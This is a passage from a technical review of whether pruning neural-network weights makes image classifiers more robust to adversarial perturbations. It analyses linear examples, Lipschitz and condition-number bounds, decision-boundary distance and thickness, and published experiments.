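The linear case avoids this problem because the radius is exact. Take a classifier with two classes whose margin is a weighted sum of six inputs, with weights (3, 2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and an image with values (1, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). These numbers are invented, and the example ignores the limits on pixel values, which would restrict the attacker further. Removing the four small weights has this effect:

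| | Margin | $L_1$ norm of weights | $L_\infty$ radius | $L_2$ norm of weights | $L_2$ radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six weights | 4.2 | 7 | 0.600 | 3.742 | 1.122 |
| The two largest | 4.0 | 5 | 0.800 | 3.606 | 1.109 |

Pruning raises the $L_\infty$ radius by a third and slightly lowers the $L_2$ radius. The margin falls by 4.8% in both cases. The $L_1$ norm falls by 29%, but the $L_2$ norm falls by only 3.6%, because squaring makes small weights contribute very little. An $L_\infty$ attacker can exploit many small weights at once, so removing them makes the attack much weaker. An $L_2$ attacker puts most of the perturbation into the inputs with large weights, which pruning keeps.

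The result also depends on the image. If the last four inputs are 1 instead of 0.1, the same pruning reduces the margin from 6 to 4, because the small weights contributed a third of it. The $L_\infty$ radius then falls from 6/7, or 0.857, to 0.80.

A simple rule separates the two cases. It is an illustration worked out from the linear formula rather than a result from the literature. Let $m$ be the margin and $n$ the $L_1$ norm of all the weights, and let a group of weights contribute $a$ to the margin and $b$ to the norm. Removing the group raises the $L_\infty$ radius when

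$$\frac{m-a}{n-b} > \frac{m}{n}.$$

Multiplying out and cancelling $mn$ gives

$$\frac{a}{b} < \frac{m}{n}.$$

So removing the group helps exactly when it contributes less margin per unit of $L_1$ norm than the whole model does. In the first image, the four small weights contribute 0.2 to the margin and 2 to the norm, a ratio of 0.1, compared with 0.6 for the whole model. In the second image, their ratio is 1, compared with 0.857 for the whole model.

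Magnitude pruning ranks weights by $b$ and ignores $a$. For a single weight, $a$ is $w_i x_i$ and $b$ is $|w_i|$, so the ratio $a/b$ is the input $x_i$, with its sign reversed if the weight is negative, and doesn't depend on the weight's size. In the first image, removing even the weight of 2 on its own would raise the radius from 0.60 to 0.64, because its input of 0.5 is below 0.6.

It may still be a poor weight to remove. Repeatedly applying the rule to this one image would leave a classifier that uses only the first pixel. That classifier would have a radius of 1 on this image but would misclassify many others. A useful criterion has to average over many images and protect clean accuracy. Weight magnitude may be a rough substitute for such a criterion if training gives small weights to pixels that are weakly predictive of the class, but the formula does not guarantee this.

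### Guo and colleagues' theorems

Guo and colleagues' theorem on linear models averages the same radius over a dataset. It assumes two equally common classes and the same clean accuracy $t$ on both. Write $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ for the average correctly classified input in each class. Let $r_2$ be the average DeepFool distance, with misclassified inputs counting as zero, and $r_\infty$ the accuracy under FGSM. Then

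$$r_2 = \frac{t}{2}\cdot\frac{w^\top(\mu_+ - \mu_-)}{\|w\|_2}, \qquad r_\infty \le \frac{t}{2}\cdot\frac{w^\top(\mu_+ - \mu_-)}{\epsilon\,\|w\|_1}.$$

The $L_2$ distance is greatest when the weights point in the direction of $\mu_+ - \mu_-$, and there is no general reason for that direction to be sparse. The bound on FGSM accuracy has the $L_1$ norm in the denominator, which favours sparse weights. This fits the results of pruning a linear classifier of digits, where accuracy under FGSM improved but the average $L_2$ distance did not.

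The $L_\infty$ half of the theorem gives only an upper bound on accuracy under attack. The bound is $t$ times the average $L_\infty$ radius, divided by the budget. Accuracy under attack can't exceed $t$ anyway, so the bound adds information only when the budget is larger than the average radius. Even then, pruning can raise the bound without raising the accuracy.

The result extends to more than two classes if each class's weights are replaced with their difference from the average over all classes. If every class gives a pixel the same weight, that weight has no effect on the decision. The result therefore depends on the sparsity of the differences between classes, which can differ from the sparsity of the weights.

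For nonlinear networks, Guo and colleagues delete each weight in hidden layer $j$ at random, independently of the others, with probability $\alpha_j$. Their theorem bounds the expected local Lipschitz constant:

$$\mathbb{E}[K_i] \le c\,\bigl(1-\eta(\alpha_1, \ldots, \alpha_{d-1}; x)\bigr).$$

Here $c$ is a product of the norms of the unpruned weights, $d$ is the number of layers, and $\eta$ increases with every $\alpha_j$. They conclude that a network becomes less sensitive as any of its weight matrices becomes sparser, and that moderate sparsity should therefore make an oversized network more robust.

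The proof sketch supports much less than this. The term $\eta$ comes from a lower bound on the probability that random deletion switches off every neuron in the last hidden layer, after which the output no longer depends on the input. In LeNet-300-100, each neuron in that layer receives signals from 300 others. If pruning deletes half of the weights and half of those 300 neurons are already inactive, the proof guarantees a probability of only $0.75^{300}$, about $3 \times 10^{-38}$, that a given neuron switches off, and all 100 neurons in the layer must do so. The guaranteed fall in sensitivity is therefore practically zero at the sparsities where networks have become more robust.

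Their argument that sparser neuron activity helps has the same weakness, because the factor is 1 whether one neuron is active or all of them are.

A simpler calculation gives a much larger reduction. Randomly deleting a share $\alpha$ of the weights leaves, on average, a share $1-\alpha$ of the sum of squared weights. The Frobenius norm is the square root of that sum, so it falls on average to at most $\sqrt{1-\alpha}$ of its original value. Deleting half of the weights in each of two layers therefore at least halves the expected product of their norms, though this product is still only an upper bound on sensitivity.

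Most pruning methods choose which weights to remove, however, and magnitude pruning removes those that contribute least to the norm. If a layer's weights follow a bell curve centred on zero, the half closest to zero hold only 7% of the sum of squares. Removing them lowers the Frobenius norm by less than 4%, compared with 29% for removing a random half. This might partly explain why random filter removal did so well in Merkle and colleagues' $L_2$ tests, but it is only a guess, because retraining changes the norms again.

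Neither calculation includes the margin, so a fall in sensitivity is not evidence of greater robustness unless pruning also preserves the margin. In a linear model without a constant term, random deletion reduces the margin and the $L_1$ norm by the same proportion on average, so the $L_\infty$ radius stays roughly the same. The $L_2$ norm falls more slowly than the margin. Deleting half of the weights leaves about half of the margin and 71% of the $L_2$ norm, so the $L_2$ radius shrinks by nearly 30%.

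Removing weights doesn't always lower the true sensitivity. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) stretches an input by a factor of at most 1.41. Setting the −1 to zero raises the maximum to 1.62, because that weight had been cancelling part of another weight's effect. The same can happen between neurons. If one neuron adds ten times a signal to the output and another subtracts nine times the same signal, removing the second makes the output ten times as sensitive.

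Removing weights can only lower the Frobenius norm, which makes it convenient for proofs. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) uses bounds of this kind for control policies, but states that they can be loose and that pruning may raise or lower a tighter local bound.

### Smaller scores with the same decisions

Dividing all the weights and biases in the last layer by ten lowers a network's Lipschitz constant without affecting its robustness. The scores and their sensitivity to the input both become ten times smaller, so the network makes the same decision as before for every possible input. In the pruned linear example, the margin would fall from 4 to 0.4 and the $L_1$ norm from 5 to 0.5, which leaves the radius at 0.8.

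*Pay attention to your loss* (2021) uses this to argue that dividing any ordinary network's scores by its Lipschitz constant gives a network with the same decision boundary and a Lipschitz constant of 1. *LiST* (2026) notes that temperature, a number by which developers often divide the scores before converting them to probabilities, has an equivalent effect. A temperature of 10 divides the Lipschitz constant by 10.

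Retraining after pruning can change the overall scale of the weights, so a paper that reports only a smaller Lipschitz constant, or smaller weight norms, may have measured a change of scale. *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity* (Wang, Liao and colleagues, 2020) is open to this objection because it bounds the local Lipschitz constant by the product of the layers' weight norms and infers that a network is more robust if its weights are closer to zero. But halving every weight in a network without bias terms reduces the product and the margin by the same factor.

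They also set the norm's parameter $p$ to 0, so that the norm counts the nonzero weights, and infer that fewer nonzero weights mean more robustness. But their theorem requires $1/p + 1/q = 1$ with $q$ equal to 1 or 2, which $p = 0$ cannot satisfy.

Their experiments give mixed support. They pruned adversarially trained networks and then retrained them on adversarial examples, using PGD at 8/255 with 100 steps. On CIFAR-10, only 4 of 31 pruned networks were more robust than the unpruned network of the same architecture. All 4 were ResNet18s, and the largest gain was half a percentage point. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, 14 of 19 were more robust. The largest gain came from removing 90% of ResNet18's weights, which raised robust accuracy from 14.43% to 17.26%. If sparsity lowered sensitivity in general, the benefit should not depend so heavily on the dataset and the architecture.

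### Sparse linear features

Models that use sparse features from the start test the linear argument more cleanly. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) compares two ways of compressing an image before classification. Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the pixels with a smaller set of weighted sums that capture most of the variation between images. In the sparse version, each sum uses only a few of the pixels, about 5% for MNIST.

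If a linear classifier with weights $u$ follows a projection $W$, the two together are still linear, with pixel weights $W^\top u$. The guaranteed radius is therefore exact:

$$\epsilon_\infty = \frac{m(x)}{\|W^\top u\|_1}, \qquad \epsilon_2 = \frac{m(x)}{\|W^\top u\|_2}.$$

With more than two classes, $u$ becomes the difference between the correct class's weights and a rival class's weights. Each rival gives its own radius, and the smallest one applies.

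Steunou and colleagues argue that zeros in $W$ reduce both norms. This is plausible for $L_\infty$. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and a component of $L_2$ length 1 that spreads its weight evenly over all of them has an $L_1$ norm of 28. A component of the same $L_2$ length that spreads its weight evenly over only 39 pixels has an $L_1$ norm of about 6.2.

The argument is much weaker for $L_2$. In the paper's formulation, ordinary and sparse PCA both use components of length 1, so zeros do not shorten them. Ordinary PCA also keeps its components at right angles to one another, which prevents $W$ from stretching any input. Sparse components may not be at right angles, and then $W$ can stretch some inputs. The general $L_2$ bound is therefore no better for sparse PCA and may be worse.

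The experiments mostly fit this difference between the norms. Steunou and colleagues replaced the linear classifier behind each projection with a small network that had two hidden layers. On MNIST, under FGSM with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.1, the PCA models fell below 80% accuracy while the sparse models stayed above 95%. At 0.2, the sparse models still reached around 70%, while the PCA models were close to guessing. PGD and a related attack with momentum gave similar gaps. Under $L_2$ attacks on MNIST, both kinds of model did about equally well at small budgets. The sparse models had a clear $L_2$ advantage in telling aeroplanes from frogs in grey CIFAR-10 images, which the general bound does not predict. Under Square Attack, which changes random square patches and needs no gradients, the sparse models had only a slight advantage.

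These are among the largest robustness differences between sparse and dense models, but they do not come from pruning a trained network. The sparse projection chose its pixels before the classifier began training, so the classifier could learn margins based on those pixels. The exact guarantees also don't apply to the nonlinear classifiers in the experiments. Steunou and colleagues acknowledge that sparsity increases the radius for a given margin but does not by itself produce a large margin, though they observed that margins remained competitive in practice.

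### Why very sparse networks become fragile

In the experiments, heavy pruning makes a network less robust than mild pruning does, so removing more weights does not always reduce sensitivity. One possible explanation uses the condition number of a weight matrix, $\kappa$, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input divided by the smallest. These factors are the matrix's largest and smallest singular values. The condition number is 1 if the matrix stretches all directions equally, and infinite if it flattens some direction completely.

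Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number*, argue that mild pruning helps by lowering the Lipschitz constant, and that heavy pruning hurts because it leaves matrices with rows or columns of zeros and very large condition numbers. For a layer that computes $y = Wx$, the condition number limits how much the relative size of a perturbation can grow:

$$\frac{\|\delta y\|}{\|y\|} \le \kappa(W)\,\frac{\|\delta x\|}{\|x\|}.$$

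Suppose a layer multiplies one direction by 1 and another by 0.01, so that its condition number $\kappa$ is 100. If the signal for the correct class lies along the weak direction, a perturbation along the strong direction only has to be a hundredth the size of that signal to affect the output equally, so the margin is small relative to the layer's sensitivity. If the signal lies along the strong direction, the same condition number does no harm. Unlike the Lipschitz constant, $\kappa$ stays the same when every weight in the layer shrinks by the same factor, but it does not show which direction carries the signal.

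Feng and colleagues' theorem does not establish the link with sparsity. It states that

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{K}{\|W\|} \le \kappa(W),$$

and they reason that pruning makes $\|W\|$ small and so forces $\kappa$ up. Their proof treats the network as a single linear layer. In such a layer $K$ is at most $2\|W\|$, so the left-hand side never exceeds 1, and a condition number is never below 1 anyway. When $\|W\|$ shrinks, the limit on $K$ shrinks with it. The inequality is true of every matrix, pruned or not.

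Their experimental evidence is stronger. They adversarially trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 and added a penalty meant to keep the condition numbers down. Robust accuracy in per cent, at 8/255, was:

| Weights removed | PGD, no penalty | PGD, with penalty | AutoAttack, no penalty | AutoAttack, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 55.25 | 57.63 | 49.92 | 54.09 |
| 95% | 51.37 | 56.32 | 45.61 | 53.54 |

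Raising sparsity from 90% to 95% lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 4.3 points without the penalty and by about half a point with it, so the fragility of very sparse networks is at least partly avoidable. The penalty, which is the logarithm of each layer's squared Frobenius norm, discourages large weights but does nothing to raise the smallest singular value. Feng and colleagues report that condition numbers stayed lower in training, but the benefit could equally come from lower sensitivity. All these networks were adversarially trained, so the results may not carry over to networks trained in the standard way.

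Low-rank compression, a related method, can make a network more sensitive. It replaces a large matrix with the product of smaller ones, which limits the number of directions the matrix can use. According to *Robust low-rank training via approximate orthonormal constraints* (2023), the remaining singular values then grow very large to match the full network's accuracy with fewer parameters. The surviving weights in a heavily pruned network could likewise grow during retraining to make up for the missing ones. *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) counters the problem in low-rank networks by penalizing the condition number of a small matrix inside each layer, which adds little overhead to training.

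Barsbey and colleagues split their bound on each layer's sensitivity into the Frobenius norm, which measures scale, and a structural factor, which measures how strongly a few neurons or directions dominate. For example, a layer with singular values (1, 1, 1, 1) and one with (2, 0, 0, 0) both have a Frobenius norm of 2, but the second can stretch an input twice as much. An adversarial perturbation along the dominant direction is amplified by that full amount.

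Removing small neurons may do little for robustness. The $L_\infty$ sensitivity of a layer is the largest sum of absolute weights going into any one neuron, so deleting the neurons with the smallest sums doesn't change it. The next layer loses some inputs, so its own sums can fall, but the neurons with the largest sums, which an attacker would most want to exploit, remain. Removing individual small weights from those neurons would lower the layer's sensitivity directly.

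### What a lower sensitivity should look like

Adversarial training shows what a real reduction in sensitivity looks like. In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) studied how it changes the gradient of a network's output with respect to the input pixels. They analysed a close variant of $L_\infty$ adversarial training for networks with one hidden layer. They proved that, as the amount of data and the network's width grow and the perturbation budget shrinks, this training selects, among the most accurate classifiers, one that minimises a combination of the classifier's complexity and the average $L_1$ norm of this gradient. In a linear model the gradient is the weight vector, so its $L_1$ norm is the same one that divides the margin in the example above.

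They then measured these gradients in ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10, with five random seeds. Training with a small adversarial budget kept clean accuracy close to that of standard training, but gave gradients with a much lower $L_1$ norm and more components near zero. They found the same trend in larger networks trained on ImageNet. They also measured Hoyer sparsity, which compares the gradient's $L_1$ norm with its $L_2$ norm, so it does not change when all the components shrink by the same factor. Hoyer sparsity increased with the budget of $L_\infty$ adversarial training, but $L_2$ adversarial training and stronger weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, did not increase it.

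The weight decay result suggests that small weights are not a reliable sign of robustness. Sparse weights also do not guarantee sparse input gradients. If pruning removes 90% of the weights in the first layer of LeNet-300-100, each pixel still connects to about 30 of the 300 neurons, so an attacker may still gain something by perturbing each pixel.

The most informative measure for a pruned network would be the margin divided by the $L_1$ norm of the margin's gradient, compared before and after pruning on the same images. Rescaling does not change this ratio, which estimates the distance to the decision boundary by treating the network as linear near the input. The estimate is too high if the network is flat at the input but steep a short distance away. An increase in the ratio is therefore convincing only if accuracy under a strong new attack on the pruned network also rises.

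## How pruning moves the decision boundary

Pruning may move the decision boundary further from the clean images, so that an attacker needs larger perturbations, or it may only shift the boundary so that adversarial examples made against the unpruned network fall on the correct side. Robust accuracy on these transferred examples rises in both cases.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a linear classifier with weights (1, 1) predicts the positive class when $x_1 + x_2 > 0$. It gives the input (1, 0.6), whose correct class is positive, a score of 1.6. The decision boundary is the line $x_1 + x_2 = 0$, and the input lies $1.6/\sqrt{2} \approx 1.131$ from it in $L_2$ distance. The nearest point on the line is (0.2, −0.2). An attacker who moves the input 10% further in the same direction reaches (0.12, −0.28), which scores −0.16 and is misclassified.

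Pruning the second weight leaves a classifier that uses only $x_1$, with its boundary at $x_1 = 0$. The old adversarial point scores 0.12, so the pruned classifier classifies it correctly. But the clean input is now only 1.0 from the boundary. A new attack can move it to (−0.1, 0.6) with a perturbation of 1.1, whereas the old attack needed 1.245 with the same 10% overshoot.

| | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (1, 0) |
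|---|---|---|
| Score of the clean input | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Score of the old adversarial point | −0.16 | 0.12 |
| $L_2$ distance to the boundary | 1.131 | 1.0 |
| $L_\infty$ distance to the boundary | 0.8 | 1.0 |

With an $L_2$ budget of 1.05, no attack can fool the unpruned classifier on this input, but a new attack can fool the pruned one. Testing only the old adversarial point would suggest that pruning had helped. Pruning did help in $L_\infty$ distance, as the ratio rule for linear models predicts, because the removed weight's input of 0.6 is below the model's ratio of 0.8. The pruned model's success on the old point therefore doesn't show whether robustness increased or decreased.

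Pruning can also introduce errors. The point (−0.2, 1) scores 0.8 before pruning and −0.2 afterwards, so if the old classifier labelled it correctly, the pruned one gets it wrong. *Task dependent Deep LDA pruning of neural networks* (2018) tested image classifiers before and after pruning on adversarial examples made for another network, a ResNet50. Some of the examples fooled only the unpruned network and others only the pruned one. When the pruned network failed, it had usually been less certain about the image than the unpruned network was before the attack.

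### Which inputs change class

Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2023), in *Samples on Thin Ice*, examined which clean images a network classifies differently after pruning. They pruned CIFAR-10 networks with three methods that combine pruning with adversarial training, using two architectures for each method and removing 90% or 95% of the weights, which gave twelve pruned networks. For each of the 10,000 test images, they estimated the distance to the unpruned network's decision boundary with Fast-Minimum-Norm, an attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class.

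After pruning, between 3.2% and 6.0% of the images went from correct to wrong, and between 1.1% and 5.0% went from wrong to correct. These changes can nearly cancel out in overall accuracy. In one ResNet18 with 95% of its weights pruned, 4.53% of the images went from correct to wrong and 4.58% went from wrong to correct, so accuracy hardly moved even though the result changed for about one image in eleven.

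The images that pruning caused a network to misclassify had mostly been close to the unpruned network's boundary. For a randomly chosen pair of one such image and one that stayed correct, the probability that the newly misclassified image had been closer to the boundary was between 0.894 and 0.955, depending on the network, where 0.5 would mean no relationship. For images that the unpruned network had misclassified, Piras and colleagues measured the distance at which the network would stop predicting its wrong class. The images that pruning corrected tended to have smaller distances than those that stayed wrong, but the corresponding probabilities were only 0.639 to 0.796. A weaker relationship makes sense because an image that leaves one wrong class may just enter another.

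Much of this result follows from arithmetic. Pruning can make a correctly classified input wrong only if it removes the input's entire margin, so inputs with small margins are misclassified first. Adding random noise to the scores would probably produce a similar pattern. The finding does indicate that, even at 95% sparsity, the boundary after retraining had moved only a little relative to most images' distance from it. It does not show whether the boundary moved towards or away from the images, because Piras and colleagues measured distances only on the unpruned networks.

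All twelve networks had also undergone adversarial training. The same arithmetic applies to standard-trained networks, so they probably behave similarly, but this is an inference and the percentages could be quite different.

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, provide some support from a network that they apparently trained only on clean images. They removed the smallest weights from a ResNet18 that sorted photographs of faces into five ethnic groups. The largest group, with 42% of the images, kept its accuracy or gained some, while accuracy for the smallest group, with 7%, dropped sharply. They proved an upper bound on the loss that pruning adds for each group. For a classifier with two classes, the bound depends partly on the average of

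$$f(x)\,(1-f(x))\,\|\nabla_\theta f(x)\|^2,$$

where $f(x)$ is the predicted probability of one class and the gradient is with respect to the weights. The product $f(x)(1-f(x))$ is largest when the probability is one half, that is, at the boundary.

But this closeness is measured by the model's scores. An image can be far from the boundary by this measure and still be close to it in pixels if the scores change steeply between them.

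### Measuring the distance before and after pruning

Testing whether the boundary has moved away requires measuring the distance on the pruned network too. Using DeepFool, Guo and colleagues found that the average $L_2$ distance rose under mild pruning and fell under heavy pruning. This is the most direct evidence that pruning can move the boundary of a standard-trained network away from the data. However, DeepFool gives only an upper bound on each distance, so some of the rise could have occurred because the nearest boundary point became harder for DeepFool to find. In their 2020 work on sparsity, Wang and colleagues also measured the smallest perturbation budget at which PGD succeeded, but on networks they had retrained on adversarial examples.

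An average can conceal opposite movements. The Carlini-Wagner attack that Merkle and colleagues ran looks for the smallest perturbation, so their $L_2$ results show how many images lay beyond each of four distances. These are the percentages for ResNet18, before and after they removed the smallest half of its weights:

| $L_2$ distance | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 61.88 | 47.73 | 34.45 | 21.64 |
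| Half of the weights removed | 60.94 | 46.41 | 34.30 | 24.30 |

After pruning, slightly fewer images lay beyond a distance of 10 from the boundary, and more lay beyond 25. These differences are small enough to be noise. If they are real, the boundary moved towards some images that were already easy to attack and away from others that were hard to attack. If it had moved away from every image, none of the four percentages would have fallen.

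The distance to the nearest boundary point also covers only one direction. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) measures distances to the boundary within a subspace that it builds up one dimension at a time, for a standard-trained network and an adversarially trained one. The boundary gets further away with each added dimension, and most of the increase comes in the first few. Distances within the subspace vary less for the adversarially trained network. Taking the same measurements before and after pruning would help show whether the boundary has moved away in many directions or only turned, as in the two-dimensional example. No one seems to have published this comparison, or a similar one for the boundary's curvature.

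Several works contain related pictures or counts, but none of them measures the distance to the boundary:

- *Layerwise Decoupling for Stable Structured Sparsification of Fully Connected Layers* (2026) draws the boundaries of small networks that separate two interlocking spirals. The boundaries look much alike, although one sparsified network needs only 7 hidden neurons and another needs 110.
- *Neural Subnetwork Ensembles* (2023) plots the loss of a ResNet56 after the random removal of half its weights, and finds that the surface looks simpler after three more epochs of training. The plot shows how the loss varies with the weights. An attacker changes the image instead.
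- *Getting Away with More Network Pruning* (2023) counts linear regions, the pieces of input space within which the network computes a linear function. The count doesn't tell us how far an image is from a change of class.

### Boundary thickness

Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, proposed another geometric measure. Draw a straight line from an image $x_r$ to an adversarial example $x_s$. Let $i$ and $j$ be the classes that the network predicts at the two ends, and let $g_{ij}(x)$ be the predicted probability of class $i$ minus that of class $j$. The thickness is the length of the stretch on which this difference lies between two chosen levels, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, averaged over many such pairs:

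$$\Theta = \mathbb{E}\left[\|x_r - x_s\| \int_0^1 \mathbb{1}\{\alpha < g_{ij}(x(t)) < \beta\}\,dt\right], \qquad x(t) = t x_r + (1-t)x_s.$$

In the main experiments on standard-trained networks, $\alpha$ is 0 and $\beta$ is 0.75, so the thickness is the distance between the point where the two classes tie and the point where the image's own class leads by 75 percentage points. A thick boundary means the probabilities change gradually.

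For a linear classifier with two classes, the thickness is a constant divided by the $L_2$ norm of the weights, if the line crosses both levels. Pruning always lowers that norm, so by this formula it makes the boundary thicker. In the two-dimensional example, with $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 0.4$, pruning raises the thickness from 0.60 to 0.85 but reduces the input's distance to the boundary from 1.131 to 1.0.

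With $\beta = 0.75$ the result reverses. The correct class leads by 0.66 at this input before pruning and 0.46 afterwards, so neither lead reaches the upper level. The measured stretch is then the whole path from the input to the boundary, which shrinks from 1.131 to 1.0. Thickness also has the same weakness as a Lipschitz constant, because halving every weight in a linear model doubles the thickness given by the formula without moving the boundary.

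In trained networks, thicker boundaries did go with greater robustness. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues found the thickest boundaries in networks trained with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. Networks with ordinary weight decay came next, and those without it had the thinnest. Accuracy on images with blur, noise and other common damage followed the same order. Among adversarially trained networks, a penalty on the absolute values of the weights also thickened the boundary. Of their experiments, this is the closest to pruning because the penalty pushes weights towards zero, but it acts throughout training and doesn't remove anything from a finished network. No one appears to have published measurements of thickness before and after pruning. Because of the problems above, such measurements would also need to include the distance to the boundary.

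### Pruning as regularisation

Jordao and Pedrini attribute their robustness gains to reduced capacity. They argue that networks with more parameters than they need are easier to attack, and that pruning acts as regularisation by removing some of the excess. They cite earlier findings that networks become more robust when they predict from an early layer.

*Deadwooding* (2022) draws the opposite conclusion from the same premise. It argues, much as Mądry and colleagues do, that a pruned network has fewer parameters and therefore a simpler boundary, which passes too close to some of the images. It supports this with an illustration rather than a measurement. Either conclusion could be right, depending on why the unpruned boundary curves. If it curves to fit accidents of the training data, a simpler one may leave more room around the images, but if it curves to avoid passing close to them, simplifying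 it reduces robustness.

If regularisation explains the gain, a smaller network should be more robust however it was obtained, and the gain should be largest for networks that overfit. Jordao and Pedrini's results only partly fit the first prediction. Averaged over FGSM and their two tests of ordinary damage, the pruned architecture gained 2.67 points with fine-tuning, but only 1.39 or 0.92 when they trained it from new random weights, and it lost 0.96 when they restarted it from the original network's early weights. The regularisation explanation fits less well with the results of Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), who used DeepFool in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* to track the average distance to the boundary during training on three image datasets. After the first epoch, this distance tended to fall, and it kept falling late in training. It was about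 the same for training and test images, and it fell even while test error was still improving. One would expect neither if overfitting had brought the boundary close. Too little capacity can't be the whole explanation either, since the same architectures kept much larger distances under adversarial training.

*HYDRA* (2020) tested the effect of capacity alone by training small VGG networks from scratch at different sparsities, some on clean images and some adversarially. As sparsity increased, the robustness of the adversarially trained networks fell faster than the accuracy of those trained on clean images. This counts against a general rule that less capacity means more robustness, although mild pruning of standard-trained networks could still be an exception.

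Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*, asked why pruning improves accuracy on clean test images. They repeatedly removed the smallest weights and retrained, with three random seeds for each experiment. At the sparsity that gave the lowest test error, the pruned networks fitted the training data at least as well as the unpruned ones, whereas regularisation would normally make the fit worse. At some higher sparsities on CIFAR-10, such as 83% for a ResNet20 and 99% for VGG-16, the pruned networks fitted the training data worse than the unpruned ones but still had lower test error.

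Pruning's regularising effect was clearer when some training images had random wrong labels. With 15%, 30% and 60% of the labels wrong, pruning lowered VGG-16's test error by 5.2, 16.1 and 34.6 points, respectively. The pruned network had largely stopped fitting the wrong labels.

These experiments involved no attacks, so they don't rule out regularisation as a cause of greater robustness. But they make it a less natural explanation for gains at 50% sparsity, where better training may matter more. Training with wrong labels would also test the regularisation explanation directly. To fit a mislabelled image, a network has to draw a boundary between it and similar images with correct labels. If pruning helps by removing these extra bends in the boundary, it should increase robustness more when more of the labels are wrong.

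### Blind spots

Merkle and colleagues suggest a different reason why mild pruning can increase robustness. Earlier work had argued that adversarial examples exploit blind spots, which are regions with little training data. Pruning removes the least important parts of a network first, and they conjecture that these parts contribute disproportionately to the blind spots. They offer this intuition in their conclusion and do not test it.

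A linear model can link the conjecture's blind spots, which are regions of input space, to the weights that pruning removes. Suppose that one pixel distinguishes the classes and 100 other pixels are zero in every image. Without weight decay, the weights on those 100 pixels keep their random starting values throughout training, because their gradients are always zero. Suppose the useful weight is 1 and the others are 0.2 in size. An image with a value of 1 in the useful pixel has a score of 1, and the $L_2$ norm of the weights is $\sqrt{1 + 100 \times 0.04} = 2.236$, so the image lies $1/2.236 = 0.447$ from the boundary. Removing the 100 small weights changes no prediction on clean images, but it increases this distance from 0.447 to 1.

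The benefit depends on how many such weights there are. With only one unused pixel instead of 100, pruning would increase the distance from 0.981 to 1, or only 2%. The example ignores limits on pixel values. Yang and colleagues discuss a related idea called boundary tilting, in which the boundary leans towards the region where the data lie and so lies closer to them than necessary.

If the blind-spot explanation is right, robustness should increase as soon as the weights are removed, before any retraining. Jordao and Pedrini's results from removing single filters fit that prediction, but they don't show that the filters were related to regions of sparse data. Removing the smallest weights or filters should also help more than removing random ones, because random removal is just as likely to take away useful parts. Merkle and colleagues' $L_2$ results are consistent with this at moderate compression,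 where pruning filters by magnitude worked better, but at heavier compression random filter pruning worked better. A more specific test would compare how strongly the removed units respond to clean and adversarial images. If they respond about equally to both, the blind-spot explanation becomes much less convincing.

### Separating pruning from extra training

Both explanations assume that the gain in robustness comes from removing weights. But the extra training that usually follows pruning also moves the decision boundary. Comparing the pruned network with an unpruned one given the same extra training separates the two effects.

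Jin and colleagues ran this control for clean accuracy, with the same number of training steps and the same learning-rate schedule. When the labels were correct, the unpruned networks with extra training did at least as well as the best pruned networks. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, removing weights made no detectable difference to test error as long as more than 1% of them remained. With wrong labels, pruning did better than extra training alone in 9 of 13 settings. The small improvements in clean accuracy that often accompany mild pruning on ordinary datasets may therefore come entirely from the extra training.

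Mickisch and colleagues observed that the decision boundary moves closer to the data as standard training continues, and they warn that longer training might reduce robustness. If so, retraining after pruning would hide part of pruning's benefit. Suppose an unpruned network has 30% robust accuracy, and pruning followed by retraining raises it to 33%. If the same extra training without pruning also gives 33%, removing the weights contributed nothing. If it gives 28%, removing them added five percentage points rather than three.

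The same problem affects the losses at high compression. Because Merkle and colleagues retrained after each halving, a network at compression 16 had gone through four more rounds of training than the unpruned one. Some of its lost robustness could come from those rounds, although nobody has shown that retraining alone can cause a 19-point drop under PGD.

The unpruned control network has to match the pruned network's learning rate as well as its number of epochs. Yang and colleagues found that boundaries became thinner each time the learning rate dropped during training, and many pruning procedures raise it again before retraining. If the control trained for the same number of extra epochs but stayed at its final, low learning rate, a difference in boundary thickness could come from the learning rate rather than from pruning.

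## Choosing which units to remove by their role in attacks

If a pruning experiment leaves the surviving weights unchanged, any change in robustness must come from the choice of what to remove, not from retraining. Some methods skip retraining but still change the surviving weights. *Supervised Robustness-preserving Data-free Neural Network Pruning* (Meng, Teo and colleagues, 2022) chooses which neurons to remove by their estimated effect on the network's outputs, but it adds each removed neuron's outgoing weights to those of a similar neuron in the same layer. The method aims to preserve robustness rather than increase it.

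### Features that change under attack

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *DeepCloak*, proposed one of the simplest criteria. They look at the last layer of features in a trained network, which feeds a linear classifier. For each training image $x_i$ they compute an adversarial example $x_i'$ and add up how much each feature $g_j$ changes:

$$v_j = \sum_i |g_j(x_i) - g_j(x_i')|.$$

They then set the features with the highest totals to zero for every input. They reason that attackers exploit features the task does not need, so the features that change most under attack should be removed.

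They tested this on four networks with FGSM at a budget of 10, presumably for pixel values from 0 to 255. The small network classifies MNIST digits and the others CIFAR-10 images. Accuracies are in per cent:

| Network | Features | FGSM, no mask | FGSM, 1% masked | FGSM, 5% masked | Clean, no mask | Clean, 5% masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-164 | 256 | 29.61 | 39.23 | 42.29 | 94.30 | 90.00 |
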